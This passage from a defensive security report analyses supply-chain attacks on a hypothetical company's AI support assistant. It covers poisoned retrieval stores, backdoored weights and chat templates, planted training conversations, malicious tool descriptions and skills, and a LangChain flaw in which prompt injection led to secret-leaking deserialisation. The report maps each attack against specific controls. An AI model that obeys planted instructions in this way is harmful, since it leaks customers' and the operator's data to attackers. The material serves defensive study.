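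This matters because MITRE has added an option to filter techniques by maturity. If Pellow used it to show only Realized techniques, the list would omit RAG poisoning, tool data poisoning, hostile tool definitions and altered chat templates. That would help attackers who choose methods nobody has yet reported. Labels can also become outdated. The July release labelled altered chat templates Demonstrated, and Malspark then found them in public repositories in November 2026.

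### OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, ranks broad risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* and suggests ways to prevent them. Unlike ATLAS, the list does not divide attacks into steps. Four of its entries cover most of the attacks discussed here: Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. These categories are looser than those in ATLAS. For example, OWASP mentions malicious pickle files under Data and Model Poisoning, although such a file can leave the data and weights untouched. Tool poisoning has no separate entry, but OWASP has a page on it, which MITRE cites in two of its three new sub-techniques.

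The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in March 2025. The taxonomy treats predictive and generative AI separately and classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it puts data poisoning and model poisoning under supply-chain attacks, whereas ATLAS uses separate techniques for how an attack enters a system and for its effect. The taxonomy discusses poisoned RAG knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection, although a false returns policy can mislead Pellow's assistant without containing any instruction.

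NIST considers what the attacker knows, which helps when interpreting experiments because an attack that needs access to the embedding model's internal calculations is harder to carry out than one that needs only a forum account. ATLAS has no field for attacker knowledge in its techniques. The three schemes also define their categories differently, so if a supplier tells Pellow that a product covers OWASP's Supply Chain entry, it remains unclear whether the product checks chat templates, tool descriptions or only software packages.

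## Does a defence against one of these attacks work against the others?

Pellow can't afford every control, so it matters whether one that it buys against malicious model files also protects the retrieval store or the tools. The five questions for telling the attacks apart have these answers:

| Attack | Who can write to the part? | What interprets it? | When does it take effect? | Whose permissions does it use? | What must the defender remove? |
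|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile code in a model file | The publisher, anyone who takes over the publisher's account, or a stranger who re-saves the model | The loading library | Usually during loading | Those of the account that loads the file | The file and anything the code installed, and any stolen keys need replacing |
| Altered weights or chat template | The same people | For weights, the software that runs the model; for a template, the template engine and then the model | Usually when a message contains the trigger | The assistant's | The template, or the whole set of weights |
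| Poisoned training data | The data vendor, its contractors, or people who post on the web | The training program | Training changes the weights, but the behaviour appears later | The assistant's | The examples and every model trained on them |
| Poisoned retrieval store | Anyone whose documents the company indexes | The search software, then the language model | When a question retrieves the text | The assistant's | The text, its copies and its source |
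| Manipulated tool descriptor | The tool's developer or the server's operator | The language model, and the client for annotations | Whenever the descriptor is in the context | Those of any tool the assistant can call | The descriptor, from the client and from open conversations |

Of these defences, limiting the assistant's permissions works against the most attacks. It can help against four of the five, because those four work through the assistant and can do only what it can do. The exception is code in a malicious model file, which runs under the account that loads the file. Checking what the loading library reads helps only against that attack.

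### Six controls applied to the support assistant

Suppose Pellow faces five attacks:

1. A pickle file copies the company's cloud keys when the server loads it.
2. A chat template adds a link to a fake support page when a customer uses a certain phrase.
3. A contractor working for the data vendor plants 90 conversations that teach the model to give the same link.
4. A forum post claims that customers can't return an opened thermostat.
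5. The heating calculator's description tells the assistant to send order confirmations to the attacker.

In the table, "stops" means the attack fails if Pellow applies the control properly. "Limits" means the control blocks only some versions of the attack or reduces the damage.

| Control | Pickle file | Chat template | Planted conversations | Forum post | Calculator's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
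| Safe format, such as safetensors | Stops | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Signature from the expected publisher | Limits: blocks files the publisher didn't sign | Limits: the same, if the signature covers the template | Irrelevant: the vendor signs after the contractor's work | Irrelevant: it would only confirm who wrote the post | Limits: blocks text the publisher didn't sign |
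| Hash pinning | Limits: blocks later changes | Limits: blocks later changes | Irrelevant: the poison was there on delivery | Impractical: new posts arrive all day | Limits: blocks later changes |
| Write control | Limits: protects Pellow's copy but not the hub's | Limits: the same | Limits: works only if the vendor restricts its contractors | Stops, if only staff can add documents about returns | Irrelevant: the operator controls the text |
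| Isolation | Limits: the code runs but finds no keys or network | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Limits, if the model answers from each document separately | Stops, if a separate model reads the description and returns only a number |
| Narrow permissions | Limits what the code can read | Irrelevant to a link in an answer | Irrelevant to a link in an answer | Irrelevant to a false answer | Stops, if the client checks the recipient against the order |

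Signatures and pinned hashes can protect more parts of the supply chain than a safe file format can, but the protection is weaker because they don't detect tampering, such as the contractor's, that happened before the signature was made or the hash was recorded.

"Isolation" refers to two different controls. Isolating the pickle file means loading it in a process without keys or a network connection, while isolating the calculator tool means using it in a separate conversation. A company with an excellent sandbox for loading models could therefore still have no protection against a malicious tool description.

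None of the six controls stops the planted conversations, or a template that was altered before Pellow first downloaded the model. Pellow can replace the template with the original developer's and read samples of the conversations. It can also add a rule in program code that removes from the model's answers any link leading outside Pellow's own website. Because the rule checks only the answer, it blocks the link to the fake support page whether it came from a template, the weights, a forum post or a tool description. The rule doesn't stop the false claim about returns, which contains no link.

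### Reasons to keep the classes separate

Official guidance on the AI supply chain sorts risks by component, and Pellow divides the work among its staff in much the same way. One engineer loads the models, a separate team buys training data, support staff edit the help pages, and a developer connects the tools. None of them would know what to check from a warning about "supply-chain compromise".

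The need for different repairs is a better reason. Suppose a customer complains that the assistant gave the wrong warranty period. Deleting a forum post helps only if the post caused the error, and repeating the fine-tuning helps only if the training data did. The engineers can narrow down the cause by sending the customer's exact message again and changing one part at a time:

| Change | If the false answer disappears, suspect |
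|---|---|
| Turn off retrieval | The retrieval store |
| Load the original developer's chat template | The template |
| Leave out the tool descriptors | A tool's description |
| Use the base model without Pellow's fine-tuning | The training data |

This test gives clues but not proof, because models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with them, their answers vary between runs, and two parts may contain the same false claim. The engineers should repeat each test several times and keep the rest of the conversation unchanged, because an earlier message may contain the trigger.

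### Reasons to treat them as one problem

In each of these attacks, a system trusts outside material more than it should. Researchers who want to treat the attacks as one class start from this similarity. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) develop the argument in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, applying it to everything an agent takes in while it runs.

Developers of ordinary software can fix its list of dependencies and check them before release, but an agent chooses some of its dependencies during the task, when it retrieves a document or selects a tool. Jiang and colleagues compare an attacker who supplies such documents or tools to the maintainer of a malicious software package. The attacker doesn't have to break in, because the agent collects them as part of its normal work.

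They divide these run-time dependencies into two supply chains:

- The data supply chain covers what the agent reads. Some attacks last for one session, such as an instruction in a web page. Others persist because the text is in a retrieval store or in the agent's long-term memory.
- The tool supply chain covers what the agent can do. An attacker can interfere when the agent chooses a tool (discovery), when the software loads the tool's code (implementation), or when the agent calls it (invocation).

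The two chains can form a loop. If Pellow let its assistant reply on the customer forum, a planted instruction could make the assistant repeat it in a reply. Pellow's software would then index the reply, and another agent might retrieve it. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment, Morris II, in which a planted e-mail made an e-mail agent leak data and pass the same text on to other agents. Deleting the original post would not end such an attack, since the agents would have copied it.

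The paper concludes that these are "interconnected supply chain vulnerabilities" and proposes a zero-trust design, in which nothing is trusted merely because it is already inside the system. Software would identify tools by verified identifiers instead of letting the model guess from descriptions. It would also mark outside text as untrusted and block any action based on that text until the software had cleaned it or a person had approved it. A second model would review each tool call before it took effect.

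The principle is sound, and the rule about links shows how one control on the assistant's output can cover several routes. But Jiang and colleagues reviewed earlier work and did not test their design, and the principle has not yet produced a single control that works for the whole system. Their summary of existing defences lists separate ones for each part of the system, including filters for retrieved text, lists of permitted tools, signed bills of materials and limited permissions.

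Provenance is also a less general defence than claimed. Even a perfect record of who wrote a forum post helps only after someone at Pellow has decided which sources to trust about returns.

Jiang and colleagues go too far when they say that security must "shift entirely" from training data and weights to run-time dependencies. Pellow still has to load a model file, and a backdoor in its weights would work even if none of the documents or tools were malicious.

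Their two chains don't separate every attack cleanly either. The calculator's description belongs to a tool, but it works like a planted document, and the harm occurs when the agent calls a different tool. In their example, the attack begins in the data supply chain, when an AI travel agent reads a blog post, and ends in the tool supply chain, when the agent installs the software library that the post recommends.

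### A skill that carries instructions and malware

The repair-order skill with a malicious "helper program" crosses the same line. Its instructions need a language model to interpret them, while the helper is an ordinary program:

| Control | Effect on the instructions | Effect on the helper program |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the skill's text | Reveals the request to install something | Doesn't show what the program does |
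| Malware scan | Usually finds nothing | May recognise the program |
| Pinning the skill's folder | Blocks later changes to the text | Irrelevant if the program is a separate download |
| Blocking downloads from the agent's machine | The agent still reads them | Stops the agent from fetching it |
| Deleting the skill | Keeps them out of future conversations | Leaves an installed program running |

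Pellow would miss the program if it treated the skill only as a prompt injection. Removing the program as malware isn't enough either, because the next conversation could install it again if the skill is still there. Blocking downloads stops the agent from fetching the program, which supports the argument for limiting permissions, but an engineer could still install it by hand at the agent's request.

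### From model output to a deserialiser

A flaw in LangChain, a popular library for building agents, allowed a planted instruction to trigger a deserialisation attack without the attacker supplying a file. The security company Cyata (2025), whose researcher found the flaw, reported it to LangChain's developers on 4 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) rates it 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

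LangChain saves messages and other objects as structured data. It marks its own objects with a reserved key, `lc`, so that it can rebuild them later. Ordinary data may happen to contain the same key, and the saving functions should have marked such data as harmless. They didn't, which allowed an attack like this:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a forum post.
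2. The model follows the instruction and puts data that imitates a saved LangChain object into an extra field of its response.
3. LangChain saves the response as part of a normal operation, such as recording a conversation or streaming events.
4. When LangChain loads the data again, its deserialiser mistakes the imitation for a real object and builds it.

The deserialiser could build only objects on a permitted list, but one of them sent a web request as soon as it was created. Because LangChain also filled in secrets from environment variables by default, that request could send a password or key to an attacker who never saw the assistant's answers. Cyata also found a permitted object that could run code if the application later used it to fill in a template, but found no way to run code through loading alone.

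LangChain's developers fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 and turned off the automatic use of environment variables. Cyata, which sells security products for agents, counted 12 affected operations but described no attacks on real users.

Banning pickle would not have helped, because LangChain uses its own format. A format is dangerous if its data can determine which objects the program reading it creates or which functions it calls. The permitted list limited those options, but one harmful entry was enough to allow an attack. PickleBall's lists of permitted calls may have the same weakness.

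A signature would not have helped either. It would have correctly shown that Pellow's own application saved the data, but the attacker had influenced what the application wrote. A filter for planted instructions might have blocked the attack at the start, and keeping cloud keys out of the process would have reduced the damage. Updating LangChain fixes the deserialiser but leaves the forum post in the store, where it can still influence answers.

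A related flaw affected LangSmith, a companion service where developers can share prompts. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45134*, a shared prompt could contain saved LangChain objects and model settings, and LangSmith's software loaded a stranger's prompt the same way as one from the user's own organisation. The developers fixed this in version 0.8.0 of the Python software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2555* (2026) advises organisations to treat prompts as "executable configuration" and review them like program code. It also warns that the fix can't protect against a stolen account inside the user's own organisation.

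Someone looking for places where a system trusts outside material would have had a good chance of finding both flaws. Sorting attacks by class might have missed them, because a team that checks model files has no reason to examine saved conversations. The classes do help engineers repair the damage, since the post, the library and the stolen keys each need different treatment. It therefore makes more sense to classify each step than to give the whole attack one label.

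### AI bills of materials

To use any of these controls, Pellow has to know what its assistant contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models, datasets and related details.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such a bill. There are 50, in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. They are voluntary and supplement the elements of an ordinary SBOM. A short bill for Pellow's assistant could contain these entries:

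| Part | Entry in the bill | What the entry doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version, producer and hash of the weights | Whether the weights contain a backdoor |
| Chat template | A separate hash | Whether the template was harmless when Pellow approved it |
| Support conversations | Vendor, method of collection and hash of the delivered file | Whether a contractor planted some of them |
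| LangChain | `langchain-core`, version 1.2.4 | Whether Pellow uses an affected operation |
| Help documents and forum posts | Name of the database and how data flows from it | Which documents it holds today and who wrote them |
| Heating calculator | Operator and web address | The description and code in use today |

The LangChain entry shows the main benefit of such a bill. When the developers announced the flaw, a company could have searched its bill for versions before 1.2.5 and found this assistant at once, instead of having its engineers inspect every application.

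The two main formats for these bills are CycloneDX and SPDX. Both can record a component's name, version, supplier, hashes and relationships to other components. sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for an automatic checker, shows that CycloneDX gives a model the type `machine-learning-model` and a dataset the type `data`. CycloneDX can also hold training details in a section called a model card, and can list outside services and their addresses. SPDX has had sets of fields for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. BSI (2025), Germany's federal cyber-security office, set CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0.1 as the minimum versions in its August 2025 guidelines for SBOMs.

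The gaps in a bill of materials have more to do with timing than with file formats. Tools typically create the bill from the files present before, during or after a build, so it can't include the forum posts that Pellow indexes next week or any new description that the calculator's server sends later. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's elements let companies list databases, outside services and tools, but none is for the text of a tool's description. The element for a model's hash can cover the weights "or other model related artifacts", so a supplier could hash the weights and leave out the chat template.

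Pellow can fill some of these gaps itself. CycloneDX allows custom properties, so the engineers could record the hash of each approved tool description there. For the retrieval store, the bill of materials could link to a separate, regularly updated list of documents with their authors and dates. The client and the search software would still have to check these records while the assistant runs, because a bill of materials cannot block anything. Other companies' software might also ignore Pellow's custom properties.

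The G7 group considered an element for how much a system can decide on its own but left it out. This matters for agents, because two assistants with identical components can pose very different risks if only one is allowed to send e-mail without approval. The group also acknowledges that a bill of materials is not enough unless companies connect it to other security tools, such as scanners for known vulnerabilities.

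### What governments ask organisations to do

Government agencies in several countries published advice on different parts of the problem in 2025 and 2026. The earliest advice was about data. According to Digital Watch's *AI data risks prompt new global cybersecurity guidance*, agencies including the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cyber-security agency) asked organisations to protect data during planning, collection, model building and operation. Their advice covered data supply chains, poisoning and data that changes over time.

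The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gave the broadest advice in March 2026. For the supply chain as a whole, they ask organisations to:

- identify all suppliers and subcontractors, and keep both an AIBOM and an SBOM or equivalent records
- put security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts
- make suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents
- work out how an attacker might get in, and prepare a response plan for the AI supply chain
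- train the staff who develop, run or use AI systems.

These measures apply to all five attacks because they concern the organisation and its suppliers. The technical advice varies more, though the agencies recommend hashes and signatures for data, models and software. They also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a downloaded model to disrupt malicious changes. This should work better against malware hidden in the weights, which works only if its bytes stay intact, than against a backdoor, which can survive further training.

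On 1 May 2026, CISA, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the agencies recommend building in security controls from the start and beginning with lower-risk tasks. Pellow could let the assistant answer questions first, then send order confirmations, and issue refunds only after it had done both safely for some time. Starting slowly limits the damage from all five attacks while the engineers learn how the assistant behaves, but a backdoor set to activate on a certain date could stay inactive until the trial is over.

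CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with partner agencies on 29 July, updates the advice on ordinary software components. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. If Pellow sells internet-connected thermostats in the EU, it will need an SBOM for their software, but the requirement may not cover the support assistant on its website.
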